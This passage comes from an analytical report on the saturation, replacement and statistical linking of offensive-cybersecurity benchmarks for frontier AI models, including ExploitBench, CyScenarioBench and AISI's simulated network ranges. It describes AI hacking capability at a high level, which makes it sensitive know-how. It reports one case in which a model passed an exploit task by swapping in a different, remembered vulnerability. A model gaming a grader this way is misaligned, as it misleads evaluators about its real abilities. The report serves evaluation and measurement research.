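A perfect score is also useless for comparing models that share it. For models A and B on n tasks, the difference between their scores is

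(1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of attempts at task i in which each model succeeded. A task that both models always solve adds 1 − 1 = 0. (So does a task that both always fail, which is why a test can be too hard to be useful.) On the corrected Cybench results, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both have 1 for all 35 tasks, so the benchmark contains no information about which is better. On CyberGym they were clearly apart.

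Near-perfect scores can hide differences too. If one model fails 1% of similar tasks and another fails 3%, they will both get 40 out of 40 about one time in five. Epoch AI thinks this kind of compression helps explain why some observers saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks they first used were close to saturated, and a large gap appeared when newer tests came out. (Some people had also compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.)

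### How long the tests lasted, and who decided

| Test | Start | Judged saturated | Time | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's rebuilt CTF set | July 2025 | by September 2026 | at most 14 months | OpenAI |
| CyberGym, level 1 | June 2025 | June 2026 | 12 months | Epoch AI, and depthfirst separately |

Three tests are too few to show that lifetimes are shrinking. The list includes only retired tests, so it leaves out any newer ones that will last longer. The lifetimes also depend on how evaluators ran the tests. In October 2025, the score on CyberGym was 67% with 30 attempts but below 30% with one attempt under the leaderboard's limit. An evaluator who allowed 30 attempts might have started looking for a replacement much earlier than one who allowed a single attempt.

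No common rule determines when a benchmark should be retired. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for their own reports, and their reasons can differ from a statistician's. Akhtar and colleagues would require the top models to have nearly equal scores. In February 2026, Anthropic's last three models had Cybench scores of 93%, 79% and 60%, which give a saturation index of only about 0.11. But Anthropic was considering the next model, and a test with only seven points left can measure little further improvement, even if it separated the previous three models well. The next model did reach 100%.

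CyberGym's creators, outside analysts and a security company all commented on whether to retire the benchmark, but none of them could make anyone stop using it. When depthfirst wrote its post, most of the industry was still publishing level 1 scores.

When developers retire a shared test, outsiders lose a common way to compare their models. In September 2026 Anthropic summarised the hacking ability of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with results from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz. Other groups created ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and OpenAI's models have scores on both. Anthropic built the Firefox test itself, and Epoch AI describes Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test as closed-source, so outsiders will find it harder to check whether Anthropic retires those two at the right time.

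## Does a score on an old test predict the score on its replacement?

To answer this, evaluators need scores from the same models on both tests. With scores for two models, they can check whether the tests rank the models in the same order, and also whether the old scores would have roughly predicted the new ones. Developers have published such scores for few pairs of models. The clearest example comes from OpenAI, which built a second set of vulnerabilities after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

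### ExploitBench and its 2026 replacement

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench as a ladder, so that a model earns credit for getting part of the way to a working exploit. For each of 41 vulnerabilities in the V8 engine, the grader checks 16 capabilities in five tiers:

- two capabilities require only that the model's input reaches the flawed code
- three require it to trigger the flaw, for instance by causing a crash
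- four give the model some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines damage to the engine
- five involve learning about, reading or changing memory beyond that barrier
- the last two are taking over the program's execution and running code of the model's own choosing

OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each vulnerability. If any attempt runs the model's own code, the vulnerability counts in full. Otherwise it counts for the share of the 16 capabilities that the model showed at least once. The score is the average over all 41 vulnerabilities. Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

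The replacement test has 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. In a footnote, it attributes Sol's score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit limits less often.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
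|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 vulnerabilities | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| June–August 2026 set, 20 vulnerabilities | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% |

Both sets rank Astra first. Scores are much lower on the new set, partly because of how it is scored. The new score counts only code execution, with no credit for partial progress. It is probably an average success rate over repeated attempts, which is stricter than taking the best of five. It can't be a count of vulnerabilities exploited at least once, because 39% of 20 is 7.8, which is not a whole number.

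The new set also includes official Chrome releases for Linux, while the old one tests V8 outside a full browser. OpenAI warns that some of the new vulnerabilities may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Epoch AI describes the 41 vulnerabilities in the original set as known or strongly suspected to allow code execution.

Partial credit can make a large difference to a model's score. In Lee and Brumley's results, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the flawed code on all 41 vulnerabilities, triggered 24 and gained some control inside the sandbox on 12, but never got further, so its code-execution score is zero. On OpenAI's partial-credit measure, the same results would earn between 12% and 31%, depending on how many capabilities the model showed in each tier.

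A rough estimate for Sol suggests that scoring doesn't explain the whole drop. Suppose Sol never got beyond the sandbox on the vulnerabilities where it failed to run its own code, so it showed at most 9 of the 16 capabilities on each. To average 78.5%, it must then have run its own code on at least 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities (51%). Claude Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts on the vulnerabilities it could exploit. If Sol was equally reliable, its success rate per attempt on the old set was at least 34%, about three times its best rate on the new set. This is only a guide, because Sol's reliability may differ from Mythos Preview's.

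### Converting one score into the other

Percentages are awkward for comparing tests of different difficulty, because a one-point gain means more near the ends of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failures, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Log-odds stretch out the ends:

L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 78.5% has 1.30, and 11.5% has −2.04. The simplest way to link the two sets is to assume that the new one is harder by the same amount of log-odds for every model. Sol's two scores then give that amount:

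L(0.785) − L(0.115) = 1.30 + 2.04 = 3.34

Adding it to Astra's log-odds on the new set gives the old score that Astra should have had:

L(0.39) + 3.34 = −0.45 + 3.34 = 2.89, which corresponds to about 95%

Astra's actual score was 100%. A model with a 95% chance of solving each of 41 independent tasks would solve all of them about one time in nine, so this result isn't surprising. Using 5.5% for Sol instead of 11.5% raises the estimate to about 98%. The new score therefore predicts the old one fairly well.

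The calculation fails in the other direction, from the old score to the new one, because Astra's old score was 100%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, and they stay infinite after subtracting 3.34. Allowing for chance, Astra's true success rate on the old set could be as low as about 93%, which the same shift turns into 32% on the new set. Someone who knew Astra's old score and Sol's two scores could therefore have predicted only that Astra would score between 32% and 100% on the new set.

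A score just short of perfect would have helped more, though not as much as one might expect:

| Score on the old set | Implied score on the new set |
|---|---|
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 98% | 64% |
| 99% | 78% |

A nine-point range at the top of the old test corresponds to a 54-point range on the new one. With 41 tasks, one task is worth up to 2.4 points, so one lucky success could move the predicted score on the new test by 20 points or more.

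The 95% estimate also rests on little data. If Sol either always or never succeeds on each of the 20 vulnerabilities, the standard error of its 11.5% score is about 7 percentage points. A true score of 20% for Sol would imply 90% for Astra on the old set, and a true score of 5% would imply 98%. The calculation also requires a model that took both tests, because the size of the shift comes entirely from Sol's scores.

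### How far contamination explains the drop

OpenAI gives one example of the contamination it suspects behind Astra's 100%. Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given in one task, then recalled a different one by its catalogue number and used it to work out an approach that let it run its own code. A single example doesn't show how many of the 41 successes depended on memory.

The grader partly protects against copying. Lee and Brumley change the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit that uses a fixed address from a published write-up fails. Their audit of the main runs found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. They accept that models, like human researchers, draw on techniques remembered from training, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. Even with a new layout, a model could still remember that another vulnerability exists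 and how to approach it. Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym has a judge to catch models that substitute another vulnerability in this way. Lee and Brumley consider such a judge unnecessary for their own grader, but Astra's switch to another vulnerability is evidence that it would be useful.

Sol's scores limit how much of Astra's old score memorisation by Astra alone could explain. If only Astra had memorised the old answers, its score should have fallen much further than Sol's. But if both scores fell by the same amount in log-odds, Astra would have scored about 95% on the old set. Under that assumption, contamination that helped Astra more than Sol may account for only the last five points.

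The calculation can't detect contamination that helped both models equally, because it would raise both old scores just as an easier test would. Sol may well have seen many of the older vulnerabilities too. Based on these four scores, shared contamination could account for anything from none to most of the 3.34.

The old and new tests may also contain different types of vulnerability. Lee and Brumley found that the eight publicly available models got much further on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, than on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Those models gained no control over memory through the compiler flaws. A new set with more compiler flaws would be harder for such models even if they had memorised nothing. To separate the causes, an evaluator would need old and new vulnerabilities of the same types, scored in the same way, with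 several models whose training data ended at different times.

However, Astra's lead over Sol doesn't depend on contamination. OpenAI also tested both models on SRE-Bench, which requires working out the logic of compiled programs without their source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and Sol solved 55.9%. In Sandbox Bench, an internal test with 22 challenges, all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days, so published solutions could hardly have helped. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one.

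### The same two models on other tests

The constant-shift assumption can be checked against other tests. If tests differed only in difficulty, the log-odds gap between Astra and Sol would be about the same on all of them.

Irregular ran three suites on both models. The Atomic Challenges are 22 narrow tasks in three domains. CyScenarioBench has ten multi-stage attack scenarios, similar to those on a cyber range. FrontierCyber, the newest suite, uses real products. The table combines Irregular's results with OpenAI's.

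| Test | Sol | Astra | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | can't be calculated |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | can't be calculated |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% | 0.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 0.4 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.5 |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 1.2 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
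| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% | 1.6 |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | 1.8 |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 2.9 |

Astra is ahead in every row, although its one-point lead on evasion is effectively a tie. For these two models, almost any of the tests would have predicted the ranking on the others. But the size of the lead varies too much for a single rule to convert scores on one test into scores on another. Adding Astra's lead on ExploitGym to Sol's 27% on CyScenarioBench would have predicted 38% for Astra, which scored 59%.

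Small samples explain some of the variation. One more success for Sol on Sandbox Bench would cut the gap there from 2.9 to 2.1. But small samples don't explain all of it. ExploitGym has 869 tasks in the version OpenAI ran and FrontierCyber has 226, and their gaps differ by nearly three standard errors if the tasks are independent. Probably the tests also draw on different skills, and Astra improved more in some than in others.

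An older test can mislead even when it isn't saturated. Sol and Astra both scored near 50% on the Atomic suite's evasion tasks, which test the ability to avoid detection by security tools. That left plenty of room for improvement, but Astra scored almost the same as Sol, even though its success rate on the long scenarios was more than twice as high. A forecaster who relied only on the evasion tasks because they were unsaturated would have concluded that Astra was hardly better than Sol.

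A third model slightly strengthens the evidence that rankings carry over between tests. In OpenAI's results, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SRE-Bench all put Astra first, Sol second and Claude Opus 5 third. But Opus 5 is close behind Sol on ExploitBench (70% against 78.5%) and far behind on SRE-Bench (12.5% against 55.9%). Refusals may have lowered the Claude score, and SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which is a different skill from exploitation. Even so, an evaluator who used the gap on one test to predict the gap on the other would have been badly wrong.

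Sol and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, come closest to a reversal between the two tests. Sol is slightly ahead on ExploitGym, by 30.3% to 28.4% in OpenAI's table. Mythos 5 leads on CyScenarioBench, by 36.7% to 27%. Epoch AI takes the Mythos 5 score from Anthropic. The ExploitGym difference is less than one standard error, and the CyScenarioBench difference is about one scenario out of ten. Neither test establishes much about models this close together, so the results don't show that the tests rank them in opposite orders.

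### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had looked alike on tests that were nearly saturated. ExploitBench gives a clearer comparison because it scores the same attempts at several stages of increasing difficulty. For each model and stage, the table shows the number of vulnerabilities on which the model showed at least one of that stage's capabilities in Lee and Brumley's main runs.

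| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 27 | 37 |
| Control memory inside the sandbox | 13 | 35 |
| Get at memory beyond the sandbox | 2 | 21 |
| Take over execution | 1 | 18 |
| Run its own code | 0 | 18 |

If the test had measured only whether the models reached the flawed code, they would have tied. Mythos Preview has a moderate lead in triggering the flaw, which is roughly what CyberGym measures, and leads 18 to 0 in code execution. Only the standard of success changes between rows, so contamination, scaffolds and the choice of vulnerabilities can't explain why the gap widens.

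The middle stages predict ranking reasonably well. Across the study's nine models, the rank correlation between triggering flaws and controlling memory inside the sandbox is about 0.9, where 1 means identical orders. Some agreement is almost guaranteed, since a model usually has to trigger a flaw before it can use that flaw to control memory. Still, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth on triggering and second on control. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, triggered 16 flaws but controlled memory with none of them, while GLM 5.1, from Z.ai, triggered 13 and controlled memory with three.

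Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitGym was much smaller, at 157 successes to 120. Lee and Brumley consider success on ExploitGym, with the standard defences off, roughly equivalent to controlling memory inside the sandbox on their own ladder. Mythos Preview led by 35 to 13 at that stage, still a proportionally much larger lead than on ExploitGym.

Mythos Preview led on both replacements, but by such different margins that neither benchmark's scores could have been used to predict the other's. Scaffolds are part of the reason. ExploitGym runs each model in its developer's own command-line tool. When Lee and Brumley let GPT-5.5 use OpenAI's tool, its count at that stage rose from 13 to 20. In a separate set of runs with reminders during the task, GPT-5.5 reached 22, but the same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8. The two benchmarks also cover different software, since most of ExploitGym's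 tasks don't involve V8.

### High scores followed by zeros

In late 2025, many models were good at single attack skills and poor at combining them. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hard Atomic tasks stayed near zero until the middle of that year and reached about 60% by late autumn. The figures are averages across the best available models, and better scaffolds contributed to the rise. Models still struggled to follow a plan over thousands of actions, remember the layout of a network and try another approach when one failed.

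Google's Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest example of a model that scored high on an old test and low on its replacement. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's "key skills" benchmark, but in the second version it solved none of 13 from start to finish. Epoch AI identifies the second version as CyScenarioBench and says Irregular confirmed that scores from different developers are comparable.

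Muse Spark, a Meta model from April 2026, followed the same pattern. In Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved four of the six hard or expert Atomic tasks at least once but completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. A developer with only the narrow results would have had good reason to expect at least a few successes from either model.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because "at least once" is a generous measure and CyScenarioBench gives no credit for an incomplete attack. Irregular saw Muse Spark survey its targets competently and sometimes break into a first system before it stalled. Partial credit for completed stages would have raised its score above zero.

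Zeros cause the same trouble as perfect scores. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, so the new test can't rank them, regardless of their scores on older tests. Their log-odds are negative infinity, so evaluators can't use either model to estimate how much harder the new test is. A score of 0 out of 13 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 21% on similar scenarios. Evaluators therefore need a model that scores somewhere in the middle on both tests. Sol comes close, with 78.5% and 11.5% on the two ExploitBench sets, but none of the first models to attempt CyScenarioBench scored in the middle on both it and an older test.

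## What did simulated networks show that isolated challenges had not?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both isolated challenges and cyber ranges, so its results show how well skill at single tasks carries over to attacks in which each step depends on earlier ones. In 2026 it reported the first complete runs of three ranges: The Last Ones in April, Cooling Tower in May and Zero Energy in December.

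### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes The Last Ones as a simulation of a four-subnet corporate network that AISI made vulnerable on purpose. A model starts with access to the network and has to reach sensitive data in a protected internal database. To do so, it must survey the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

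AISI divides the attack on the range into 32 steps and counts how many the model completes, so an incomplete attack still earns credit, unlike in CyScenarioBench. The steps aren't equally hard, so a model that completes 16 isn't necessarily halfway to finishing.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model works in a simple scaffold with a standard set of security tools. It can use up to 100 million tokens in a run, far more than it can hold in memory at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work as the run goes on.

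Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but it also contains ordinary IT systems. Neither range has defenders or penalizes a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

### What the isolated scores implied

Before April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. To turn that figure into a forecast for a 32-step attack, a reader needs some assumption about how the steps combine. The simplest is that the model has the same chance p of completing each step and that its first failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing all n steps is then pⁿ. For a model that succeeds at 95% of steps, that gives:

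0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 73% | about 1 in 24,000 |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Most steps in The Last Ones are probably easier than an expert CTF task, so 73% is too low an estimate of the success rate per step. But the CTF results don't provide a better estimate, and the forecast depends heavily on it. On a test of 40 isolated steps, a model with a 95% success rate would typically score 38, and one with a 98% success rate would score 39. An evaluator would reasonably call that a tie, but the second model would complete a chain of 32 steps almost three times as often.

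### Results in April and May 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps and no complete runs.

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network. It got stuck in the IT systems, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The failure also shows how little a result on one range can establish about another, because the model sometimes took over a whole office network but could not get past the IT systems, the more familiar part of the industrial one.

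In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier given its count as 2.)

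The increase from 3 to 6 complete runs is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes in 20 runs would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time by chance, by Fisher's exact test. The first success on Cooling Tower is separate evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. Anyone who looked up "Mythos Preview" in April would have found a result for the earlier version only.

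AISI's expert CTF tasks separated the models roughly as the range did. The CTF figures in this table are those in Digital Watch's report.

| Model | Expert CTF tasks | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with the newer checkpoint |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near 70% on the CTF tasks and finished the range, while GPT-5.4 did not finish it. GPT-5.5's small CTF lead over Mythos Preview is meaningless, since AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier. The CTF scores roughly separated the models that finished the range from the one that didn't, but they didn't indicate that a score of about 70% would go with a 30% chance of finishing. A reader who multiplied the CTF success rate across the range's steps would have expected no complete runs.

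AISI bases its estimate of the trend in time horizons partly on six isolated tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. On The Last Ones, which takes an expert about twice as long, both models failed most of their first ten attempts with a limit 40 times as high. Six tasks are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the range was hard for reasons other than how long it takes a person.

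### Why recovery from errors matters

The multiplication above assumes that the first failure ends the attack. On The Last Ones it doesn't, because the model can notice that something went wrong and try again. Suppose a model succeeds at a step 73% of the time and gets three independent tries at each. Its chance of completing a step rises to

1 − 0.27³ ≈ 0.98

and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 1 in 24,000 to about 53%. Neither number is a serious forecast for any model. But the isolated success rate is the same in both cases, and everything else depends on whether the model can recover.

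Real attempts aren't independent. A model that has misunderstood the network may make the same mistake three times, or damage something it needs later. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* lists such self-inflicted errors among the reasons why models that do well on single tasks fail at longer attacks. Irregular argues that single-task tests hide these failures and so underestimate operational risk. But as long as a model can't recover from its mistakes, its single-task scores seem to overstate its ability to carry out complete attacks. The scores start to understate the danger when models learn to recover, because single-task tests don't measure that improvement.

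AISI's results at different token budgets fit this explanation. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that on The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, while the newest ones improve steeply after the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. Better recovery would produce this pattern, since a model that can't get out of a dead end gains nothing from more tokens, but better planning or note-keeping could too.

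The assumption that all steps are equally hard is also doubtful. If they were, and the first failure ended the run, the average number of steps completed would be

p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

If every step had the same chance of success, Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply that it succeeded at each step about 97.6% of the time and finished 46% of its runs. It finished 30%. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply that it finished 22% of its runs, but it finished none. Each model had ten runs, so chance could explain both shortfalls. A few very hard steps late in the chain could also explain them, because models would get far into the network and then stop.

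Retrying costs a model only tokens when nobody is watching. To see how much that could matter, suppose the model may retry a step indefinitely, but after each failed try there is a probability d that a defender notices and shuts it out. Its chance of completing a step is then

p / [p + d(1 − p)]

If each try at a step has a 73% chance of success and there is no defender, the model always finishes eventually. If a defender catches 5% of failed tries, and each catch ends the attack, the model completes all 32 steps 56% of the time. If the defender catches 20%, the model completes them only 10% of the time. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that tests should include active defenders, although this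 makes them more expensive and the results dependent on the defenders' skill.

### Two open-weight models

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, provide two more comparisons. GLM-5.2 did somewhat worse on the range than its isolated scores suggested. It came closest to Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 narrow hacking evaluations, as summarised in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Matching it to a closed model by its isolated scores would therefore have placed it about one release too high.

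Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better on a simulated network than one isolated test suggested. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran the model on ExploitBench, the isolated test, and The Last Ones, the simulated network, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did not run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading US models did so on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

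Kimi K3 was well behind on both tests, but it could carry out an attack from start to finish even though it scored zero on ExploitBench. ExploitBench uses flaws in a heavily protected browser engine, whereas AISI built The Last Ones to be vulnerable. A model can complete a long chain of fairly easy steps even if it fails at a single very hard one.

### Zero Energy

AISI did not plant an attack route in its next published range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, administration and research. The defences include single sign-on,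 a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines.

The model starts on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's Windows systems. It has to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password belonging to the research section's main administrator. AISI gave the models this objective without any hints or internet access. There was no planned route, so AISI could not count steps from a list the way it had on The Last Ones.

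Earlier results gave good reason to expect models to fail. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that nine leading models tested by the consultancy Booz Allen all scored near the maximum on a planted flaw but zero on a genuine flaw in a large software library, which none of them had seen before. AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It made that mistake after a year of raising its forecasts, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports its admission that progress had still exceeded them.

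| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

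Even the first time AISI used the range, success rate did not distinguish the two Astra models. But the newer model took well under half the time and cost well under half as much. Evaluators who recorded only whether a model succeeded would have missed this difference.

Older tests, including Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, had predicted that Astra would beat Sol, but their scores gave no sign that Astra would succeed in every run on Zero Energy and Sol in none. One possible explanation is that a modest improvement at each step of a long chain can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. A model that completed each step 99.2% of the time would finish a 32-step chain without retries in about 78% of runs, while one that completed each step 91% of the time would finish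 in only 5%.

The difference might also be due to one obstacle that both Astra models could overcome and Sol could not. The 23 successes are evidence mainly about this one network, just as repeated attempts at a single Cybench task are evidence mainly about that task.

AISI's account of how the models worked makes a single obstacle plausible. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested those hypotheses with experiments they designed, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. A perfect score on The Last Ones would not have shown that a model could do such research, because the designers had built in a usable route for it to find.

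### The limits of the Zero Energy result

An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing servers. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the target and that AISI's own checks had missed the router error. AISI describes this starting position as "assumed compromise". The next version will isolate the network better and test models from both outside and inside it.

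The error undermines any claim that the models broke into a hardened company from outside. It matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where models also start with access to the network. If the error was also present during Sol's runs, it can't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded.

AISI acknowledged several other limits, which Help Net Security lists:

- AISI ran the models with their safeguards off.
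- The range had automated protection but no security team, and neither a person nor an AI responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
- The objective was narrow. Recovering an administrator's password hash isn't the same as stealing the company's research or shutting it down.
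- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations use cloud services to manage logins and security.
- It had no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that accumulate in a working company.

The missing updates and disabled protections probably made the range easier than a real network. The lack of users and old systems may have made it harder, since attackers often get in through both. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, which is one reason the NCSC urged organisations to strengthen their defences.

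CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the two models' performance on this network, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve it. But the models might do worse against a company with a working security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade one. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, which would have given a security team time to notice it.

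## Can old and new tests be placed on one scale?

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on both ExploitBench sets made it possible to compare results across them, which statisticians call linking. A school can do the same when it changes its maths exam by having one class sit both papers. The class's marks show how much harder the new paper is, and teachers can then compare pupils who sat only the old paper with pupils who sat only the new one.

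A retired test is still useful for linking. It may no longer separate the best models, but it still separates weaker ones, and models that took both it and a newer test allow those weaker models to be compared with the newest. (A test with high pass rates can also confirm that a model has reached a certain level, or reveal that a new version has got worse, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out.) Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a much larger example of linking, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the models that took several of them.

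### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability and is lower when the tasks vary widely in difficulty
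- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the logistic function is the inverse of log-odds, the log-odds of the score equal α_b(C_m − D_b). The constant shift used earlier for ExploitBench is the special case in which both tests have the same slope.

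Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) the same difficulty on the index, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Because of this difference, a model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better but saturates sooner.

Only differences in capability and difficulty are meaningful, because adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index value is not a percentage, and Epoch AI notes that it has no maximum.

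Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They had to link the benchmarks even though about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. Cybench was the only hacking test among the 38. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve. The two shapes differ most near 0% and 100%, and scores on saturated tests are close to 100%. When a model's score rises from 97% to 99%, the estimated gain in capability therefore depends partly on which curve is used, and the data doesn't clearly favor either.

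### A worked example

Suppose three invented models take an old test and its replacement, each with 50 tasks.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 solved (40%) | 0 solved (0%) |
| Y | 40 solved (80%) | 10 solved (20%) |
| Z | 50 solved (100%) | 35 solved (70%) |

Set the old test's difficulty to 0 and both slopes to 1. Y's capability is then the log-odds of its old score:

C_Y = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386

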